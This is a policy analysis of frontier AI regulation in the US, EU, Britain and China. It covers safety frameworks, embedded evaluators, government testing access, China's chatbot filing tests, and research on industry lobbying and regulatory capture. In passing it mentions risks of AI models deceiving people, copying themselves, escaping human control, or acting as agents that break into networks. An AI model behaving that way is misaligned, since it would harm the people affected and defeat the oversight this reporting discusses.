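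Companies can also put their legal promises in a separate document. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and its Responsible Scaling Policy does not use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The company calls the goals in its safety roadmap "nonbinding but publicly-declared". This lets it publish ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but a state may be unable to enforce the most ambitious text.

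Version 3.0 took effect eight weeks after SB 53 did. Anthropic did not mention fines among its reasons for dropping the pledge to pause, and the timing alone does not show that fines influenced the decision.

Even a separate document carries some legal risk, because a state can sue a company for misleading the public about safety, as California has sued OpenAI. This gives companies an incentive to make modest promises they can keep rather than ambitious ones they might break. Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would.

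### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms control. All the leading companies would have to take part, and each would have to show credibly that it had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider the proposal "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

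Employees have also pressed for a slower pace, including in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Some researchers left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Soon afterwards, in September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The table compares the three steps he proposed with what had happened by early December.

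| Step | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts |
| Democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of AI | The White House accord covers controls and audits but does not limit the pace |
| The United States works with China on safety while keeping its export controls | The White House has announced an incident-reporting hotline with China |

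An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and talk to its developers, whereas outside testers normally see only a finished or nearly finished product. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

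This criticism is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's policy bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, and there seems little reason to hold evaluators with far greater access to a lower standard. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators, but in October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to.

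Better access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Whether the companies have slowed down

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The company has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It may postpone the training again if the improvements are not good enough. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

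Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes the next generation more capable. Safety and security research can continue once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its competitors did not wait too.

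Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules in many areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed every AI regulation. On both points he asks for more than most of the industry does. But he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

Critics doubt that Anthropic is slowing down enough. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company in a statement on 18 November for racing towards AI that can build its own successor. Its chair, Max Tegmark, claims that Anthropic warns the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages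 other companies to race too, and he considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models since September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed training their successor, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The companies say they promised to moderate the pace, not to stop. Without an agreed measure of pace, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have kept that promise.

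## How Britain and China oversee frontier models without a dedicated statute

Britain also bases its oversight of frontier models on voluntary agreements. The government promised a binding law in 2024 but had not published a bill by early December 2026. China has no general AI law either, but its agencies issue binding rules under older statutes. A company needs clearance from these agencies before it offers a chatbot to the public.

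### What happened to Britain's promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its plans, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

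The government then told a House of Commons committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government promised to consult shortly on a bill and to give its AI testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), a statutory basis. Computer Weekly's spring 2026 opinion piece complained that neither the consultation nor a draft bill had appeared.

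Britain's planned bill was a narrow one that would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, postponed it in favour of a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were fighting a government plan to let developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Adding copyright made a bill about a few developers depend on settling a much larger dispute.

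Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that the larger bill also looked very unlikely by then, and that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed this. When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable in January, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government did not speculate about future legislation (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan kept responsibility for AI when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

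In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September how the government was responding to the summer's hacking incidents. He listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, new security guidance, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make organisations that run essential services manage cyber threats. He did not mention a frontier AI bill.

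### Why the government has waited

Ministers have mainly argued that most AI should be regulated where people use it. In a second written answer, in February 2026, Narayan said the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated this way. Existing authorities, such as the data protection, competition and communications regulators, would apply their own laws. Germany, France and Italy made a similar argument about the EU AI Act in 2023. This argument is a good reason not to write one law for all AI, but it does not explain why Britain lacks a law for the few developers the manifesto singled out.

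Mediafax instead attributes the first delay to the government's wish to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. According to *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin also suspects a "Washington effect". The timing fits, but neither account includes a document in which ministers say so. Disagreement inside the government may be another cause. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

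The government has also maintained the threat of legislation. Narayan told Reuters in August that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This gives developers a reason to cooperate with AISI, but the threat becomes less convincing each year without a bill.

### How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

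AISI is a British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The developers get free expert testing and some credit for cooperating, while the government learns about a model before the public can use it. Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023, and it has more than a hundred technical experts. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about eight times that of its US counterpart.

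Under this arrangement, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024, according to Narayan's September statement. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Narayan claimed in August that, outside the United States, only Britain had access to almost every frontier model from major Western companies.

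Weeks later, Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain US organisations could use the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic has not publicly said whether the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

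AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. On 12 October Narayan announced that, after talks with the US government and the companies, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Britain secured access. But the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not by itself prove that Britain regained the access it had lost.

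Even with full access, AISI could not compel a developer to act on its findings. If its testers conclude that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are too weak and the developer disagrees, AISI can explain its findings and offer to help, but the developer can still release the model the next day.

### What Parliament has asked for

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026, arguing that AI's threats to human rights were serious enough to need new legislation. The bill would cover subjects well beyond frontier safety, such as discrimination. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

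A Commons committee made a more detailed proposal in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause training or block a model, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

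The committee would keep that regulator separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had warned that giving AISI regulatory powers would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. Developers may speak less freely to a body that can fine them. But a separate regulator would need the same technical information, so a law would still have to specify whether AISI must pass on what developers tell it.

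Ministers have so far preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan said in October that the changes would address loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty for AI developers. She said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the victims of an attack. In that case, a hospital would have to report an AI agent that broke into its network, but the agent's developer would not have to.

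Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, when he told senior members of Parliament that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on in 2027. The principles include prompt incident reports and checks by independent experts. But in the announcement, the government only asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help, and the only bill it promises to pass is the cyber bill (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

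### How China makes binding rules for AI

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. It writes "measures", binding rules that rank below laws passed by the national legislature and regulations issued by the State Council, the country's cabinet. The CAC can base these measures on existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, so it does not have to wait for a new statute. Other ministries often sign the final text.

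The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) show how quickly Chinese agencies can make rules without a dedicated statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

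The final measures were easier on developers than the draft:

- The draft made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate. The final text requires effective measures to improve its quality.
- The draft gave a company three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat prohibited output. The final text has no such deadline.
- The final text exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China.

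Technical standards fill in the details of China's rules. The national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, includes officials, state research institutes, universities and companies. Standards list the organisations that helped draft them, so outsiders can see which companies took part but not which clauses they wrote. Most of these standards are formally voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow the one on generative AI because it sets out the security assessment that officials expect to see.

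### What a company must file

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public goes through the following process:

1. It tests the model against the standard, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with a description of its training data and its list of blocked keywords.
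3. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the service and must display its filing number.

Although it is called a "filing", this procedure works more like a licence than a notice to the government. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that builds an app on another company's accepted model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

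The tests are mainly about content. The standard's list of risks begins with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and also includes discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities could therefore pass. Because the 2023 measures exempt models not offered to the public, they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, though China's general laws against hacking still would.

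### The general AI law and frontier risks

The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft AI law to the national legislature. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars published their own proposals, which gave academics and companies a text to debate. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed the law. That October, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. The article mostly directs the state to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen safety supervision, and it sets out no duties for frontier developers.

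Frontier risks appear mainly in documents that companies can ignore without penalty. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI mention models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no tests for these abilities. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), written by a state cybersecurity centre with research institutes and companies, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risk by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it.

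Research institutes have gone further than the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that developers should not cross. It resembles the safety frameworks of US companies. California would require a large developer to follow such a framework after publishing it, but China has no equivalent rule.

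### The 2026 rules on human-like AI services

China can still regulate a specific problem quickly. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users, such as companion chatbots. It accepted comments for 30 days, and final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the draft.

Under the draft, a service would remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. A provider would also need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The CAC could move quickly partly because the subject was narrow and the agency already supervised the companies. But the rules depend on how a product behaves towards its users, so they do little about a frontier model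 that finds software flaws or speeds up AI research.

### What outsiders can see of China's negotiations

Comparing drafts shows what changed but rarely why. The CAC does not normally publish the comments it receives, and companies in China do not have to disclose their lobbying as they do in Washington. The changes to the 2023 measures suited developers, but ministries that wanted economic growth may have asked for them too. China's public record contains nothing comparable to Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 or the confidential company papers that campaigners obtained in Brussels.

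*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is one of the more detailed accounts of how China writes its AI rules. It describes how ideas from scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies reach the ministries, which adapt them to the Communist Party's priorities and their own. This is good evidence that companies and academics have some influence, but much weaker evidence about whose view prevailed on a particular clause or what agencies say to each other before a draft appears.

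### How the two countries compare

| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No frontier bill more than two years after the 2024 King's Speech | About four months from draft to binding rules on generative AI, and less than seven on human-like services |
| Openness of bargaining | Public hearings, letters and ministers' answers, but private talks between AISI and developers | Public drafts, but unpublished comments and private talks between ministries |
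| Legal force | Developers choose whether to give AISI access | Public services need an accepted filing, and regulators can suspend those that break the rules |
| Accumulated complexity | Few duties specific to frontier models, but several regulators applying general laws | Several sets of measures, with separate filings and technical standards |

China makes rules faster than Britain only below the level of a statute. Its general AI law has stalled, much as Britain's bill has. While legislators wait, the CAC can use powers it already has, but AISI has only its agreements with developers.

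Because China has regulated quickly, companies there also have more sets of rules to follow. A company launching a companion chatbot on its own model may have to follow the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 rules on synthetic media and on generative AI, the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, and now the rules on human-like services. A British developer has fewer documents to read, but it cannot know which duties a future bill would create.

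Outside groups also have different opportunities to influence the rules in each country. A British safety group can question ministers in public, but it has no frontier bill to propose changes to. A Chinese research institute may get 30 days to comment on a full draft, but it then has to guess whether its comments had any effect by comparing the draft with the final text.

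## Whose demands end up in the rules

The United States and the EU publish more about their negotiations than China does, so researchers there can read meeting records and interview participants as well as compare drafts. Even with this evidence, it is hard to prove that a company caused a rule to change.

### How researchers measure influence

The most direct way to tell whose demands end up in the rules is to compare what each party asked for with the final text. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 US federal regulations that agencies had sent to the White House budget office for review. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text before and after the review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*. Rules were more likely to change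 when only business groups had lobbied, but the study found no such pattern for public interest groups.

Software can measure how much a text changed, but a large change may not be the one a lobbyist wanted. Even when a change exactly matches a lobbyist's demand, officials may have made it for their own reasons. A company may also ask for 60 days in the hope of getting 30, so a demand that looks half met may be a complete success. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 and got what they wanted when the governor vetoed it, but comparing texts would miss this because a veto doesn't change the text.

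Attendance records show who had access to officials, but little about what they requested. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that rules discussed at meetings during the budget office's review were 29% more likely to change than other rules. But lobbyists probably ask for meetings about controversial rules, which might have changed anyway.

Interviews can help with this, because participants know about phone calls and private drafts that no public record contains. But participants may exaggerate their own influence, or blame an opponent for a decision that had several causes. The investigation into privileged access to the EU Code combined all three methods but found only one change that closely followed a known company request.

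### What studies of AI companies found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on US policy, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

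| Channel | What a company does | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influences which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies and takes part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers who then advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Controls what policymakers learn about its technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefits from policymakers' respect for its people | 7 |
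| Media capture | Influences news coverage that policymakers read | 7 |

These numbers measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how often it changed a rule. The interviewer also showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. One European expert cited attempts to raise the EU AI Act's computation threshold so that the law would cover fewer models.

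Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), are far more critical of both companies and governments. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and to avoid existing law, including violations and contentious readings of privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour law. Among the most frequent justifications was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. However, the total covers much more than influence over new rules, because it includes cases where companies broke existing laws rather than persuading legislatures to weaken them.

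Tran and colleagues used US public comments to test a narrower idea, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They found little support for this in the comments themselves. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did in comments of equal length. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and their associations citing the law.

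Civil society groups, as well as companies, promote their own research in their comments. Just 38 organisations made more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. The study did not examine whether any of this evidence changed a rule.

### What older research found about business influence

Researchers have studied public comments for longer in other fields than in AI. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules but other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Some earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

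This advantage may exist partly because other groups are often absent from the technical discussion. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. The regulated companies submitted the vast majority of detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials.

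The type of request also affects whether an agency agrees to it. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. This probably helps companies with specialist lawyers, who can find many unclear phrases in a long draft. Clarifications that matter little individually can together narrow a company's duties.

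Public pressure works less reliably. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns aimed at federal agencies, found that coalitions succeed more often when more members of Congress support them. But public interest groups run most of the public campaigns, and legislators disproportionately side with coalitions led by business.

These studies cover agencies that write detailed rules under existing statutes, but legislatures have written most US frontier AI rules so far. The findings are most relevant to New York, where the new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations. If only developers send that office detailed comments, its rules will probably reflect their concerns.

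Another approach is to have the opposing sides write a rule together. In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency sets up a committee of regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and normally needs unanimous agreement. Coglianese explains that the agency then usually proposes the agreed text and invites comments in the ordinary way. Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits.

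*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that negotiated rulemaking neither saved time nor reduced litigation. Agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules in 13 years, compared with more than 3,000 ordinary rules each year. Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. Twelve rules is a small sample, and other scholars have disputed Coglianese's method, but his explanation that formal negotiation can give the parties more to disagree about is still plausible.

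The drafting of the EU Code resembled this process, since companies, rightsholders and civil society groups all took part. But the independent chairs decided what each draft contained and did not need everyone's consent, so Meta could not block the Code, though it refused to sign it.

### Which demands the final texts met

The table compares demands with results in five negotiations. Its developer category includes trade groups and investors, and its civil society category includes rightsholders, independent experts and sponsoring legislators.

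| Rules | What developers wanted | Did they get it? | What civil society and its allies wanted | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Put the main duties on companies that deploy models | No | Binding rules for the developers of models | Yes |
| | Pause the duties for general-purpose models for two years | No | Disclosure of copyrighted training material | Partly, in a summary |
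| EU Code of Practice | Remove discrimination from the mandatory list of risks | Mostly | Keep risks to fundamental rights mandatory | Partly |
| | Less external evaluation | Partly, through two exceptions | A list of every title used in training | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days to report an incident | Yes | Independent audits | No |
| | 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty | No | Protection for all whistleblowers, including contractors | Partly, for certain employees |
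| New York's RAISE Act | Defeat the bill | No | A ban on releasing dangerous models | No |
| | Remove key provisions | Mostly | Incident reports within 72 hours | Partly, for fewer incidents |
| Congress, no law yet | A federal ceiling on state rules | In the FRONTIER Act, on three subjects | Mandatory independent audits | In the FRONTIER Act |
| | A judge's approval before the government halts a model | Not in the FRONTIER Act | A federal floor that allows stricter state laws | Only in Trahan's November revision |

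Voluntary commitments do not fit this comparison well, because companies write many of them alone or agree on the text privately. China does not publish companies' comments, and Britain has no frontier bill to compare with anyone's demands.

In the four completed negotiations, developers got all or most of what they wanted on three of eight points. Their opponents did so on one of eight and got part of what they wanted on four more. Different examples could change these totals, so they are not a reliable score.

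Developers usually failed when they tried to avoid binding duties altogether, as with the AI Act and the RAISE Act, but they did better when they asked for a narrower duty or a longer deadline. Civil society groups often won a new duty and then lost part of it, as with New York's incident-reporting duty.

### What lobbying and campaign money bought

Industry has more lobbyists than its opponents. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. The count covers all AI issues, most of which have little to do with frontier models.

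Election spending is now much larger than the leading developers' direct lobbying. Public First and Leading the Future together spent more than 30 times as much on the 2026 congressional elections as OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of that year.

The clearest test of election spending was the campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the New York Assembly. He ran for Congress in Manhattan and promised mandatory incident reporting and independent tests of frontier models. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%.

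Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity. Political committees that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much to help Bores, but he still lost, so the side with more AI money does not always win.

Lasher had other advantages. He was a protégé of the district's retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, and had the support of Governor Hochul. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him. Transformer adds that the attacks may even have made Bores better known. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

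Such spending may also influence legislators it never targets. In 2024 Fairshake, a committee financed by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Transformer suggests that Leading the Future was trying to send a similar warning by opposing Bores. If that warning leads a legislator not to sponsor an AI bill, researchers who count votes and amendments will miss its effect. But the warning may not last. Brown won back a seat in the Senate in November 2026, after a campaign that CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes as partly about data centres.

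### What voters want

Voters are worried about AI, but it is less clear from polls which frontier rules they would support. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring describe the same 56% as voters who cared about "AI and data centers", but a voter who cares about data centres because of electricity bills may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

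The wording of a question can also make an issue seem more or less important. Over half of voters may agree that AI was a major factor when a pollster asks directly. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that when a Wisconsin poll compared issues, voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Wording had an even larger effect in the rival polls on SB 1047.

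Voters also approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on energy use. More than half were in Ohio, so the results don't measure national opinion, and none set rules for AI models.

A survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026 helps explain the result. It found that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

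Candidates can therefore win votes by opposing data centres without taking a position on audits or computation thresholds. The election still strengthened safety groups' bargaining position, but legislators will have to decide the details without clear instructions from voters.

### Capture by developers or reliance on their knowledge

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are hard to prove. Their experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and competition. An exemption for open-source models might look like capture to an expert who cares most about safety and like good policy to one who cares most about competition.

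In the classic theory of regulatory capture, large companies want strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that some analysts saw this motive in Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's praise for the EU's data protection law as a model for AI regulation. The theory does not fit the state frontier laws well because their revenue thresholds spare most newcomers, so if developers have captured these laws, they did it by weakening them.

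But regulators need help from developers even when nobody is trying to capture them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An honest official may defer to a company because no one else understands its model. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, says that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. He warns that relying on companies for all technical knowledge makes regulators less accountable to the public.

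He also finds problems with the usual solutions. A regulator can borrow staff from a company, but those employees may expect to return there. An advisory council can include several points of view, but someone has to choose its members.

One way to tell reliance from capture is to ask whether a concession depended on information only developers had. The EU Code makes an exception for developers that cannot find evaluators, and its chairs needed practical information about the shortage to write it. Reliance is therefore a reasonable explanation, although the exception also benefits companies.

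Secret technical knowledge is a poor explanation for some of the changes to SB 53, because legislators did not need it to cut the maximum fine or drop the audits. These changes look like political concessions to the bill's opponents. They do not prove capture, since legislators also had reason to worry about a second veto.

Developers often disagree, as they did over SB 53 and the EU Code, and this makes complete capture less likely. A legislator who hears from one developer that a test is impossible can ask a competitor that already runs it. This check is much weaker when most developers want the same thing, such as federal rules that replace some state laws.

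Other industries may also try to control AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, law, finance and the media among the groups whose interests AI could threaten. Their complaints may be justified, but they can delay rules on other subjects, as the copyright dispute delayed Britain's frontier AI bill.

The evidence as a whole suggests that large developers have considerable influence over the rules but do not control them. They have rarely blocked binding duties that both a legislature and an executive wanted, but they have often narrowed those duties. Governments could reduce this influence by hiring more experts of their own, as Wei and colleagues recommend and Britain has done.

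## Why the rules grow more complex

Developers that cannot block a duty often try to narrow it, which usually takes an extra clause, so bargaining is one likely cause of complexity. But between 2024 and 2026, most of the added complexity came from governments adding new laws and guidance alongside the old ones. The main frontier AI texts did not become steadily more complicated over that period.

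### Six sets of rules compared

Length, one of the four measures of complexity, is worth comparing only between texts from the same legislature, because drafting customs differ between legislatures. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, a review by Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach of research on why rules accumulate, cites Cooter and Ginsburg's finding that the same EU provision produced statutes of different lengths in different member states.

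California's two bills are a fair comparison. Including the official summary at the front of each, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has about 55,500 characters and the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has about 47,100, or 15% fewer. The main chapter of SB 1047 defines 15 terms, while SB 53's defines 12.

The table compares six sets of rules on the other three measures. "Thresholds" counts the numbers that help determine which developers or models the rules cover, or which tier they belong to. "Further documents" means rules or guidance about developers' duties that officials or others write after the main text.

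| Rules | Tiers | Thresholds | Further documents | Overlap with other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | One | Four | Three, updated every year | Adds to all existing law |
| SB 53 | Two | Two | Optional regulations accepting a federal reporting rule | Overrides city and county rules |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Two | Two | Regulations by the new office | Can accept a federal rule on incident reports |
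| Illinois SB 315 | Two | Two | No licensing rules for auditors | Gives way to a federal rule that also requires audits |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Three | Five | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Overrides state duties on three subjects |
| EU AI Act and Code | Two, plus an open-source exemption | Four, two of them in guidelines | At least five | Shares supervision of some products with national authorities |

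SB 1047's four thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million for a new model, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for a fine-tuned one. The EU's five documents are the Code, the guidelines, the template for training summaries, the regulation on evaluations and proceedings, and the report on risk responsibility.

Exceptions are harder to count consistently, but each of the two California bills excludes three kinds of harm from its central definition, such as harm from information that was already public. SB 53 also specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

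The number of thresholds fell after SB 1047 and rose again only with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. The number of laws has grown more steadily. At the start of 2024, no US state had a frontier AI law. By the end of 2026, three had passed one, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were in force.

### Rules have also accumulated in other fields

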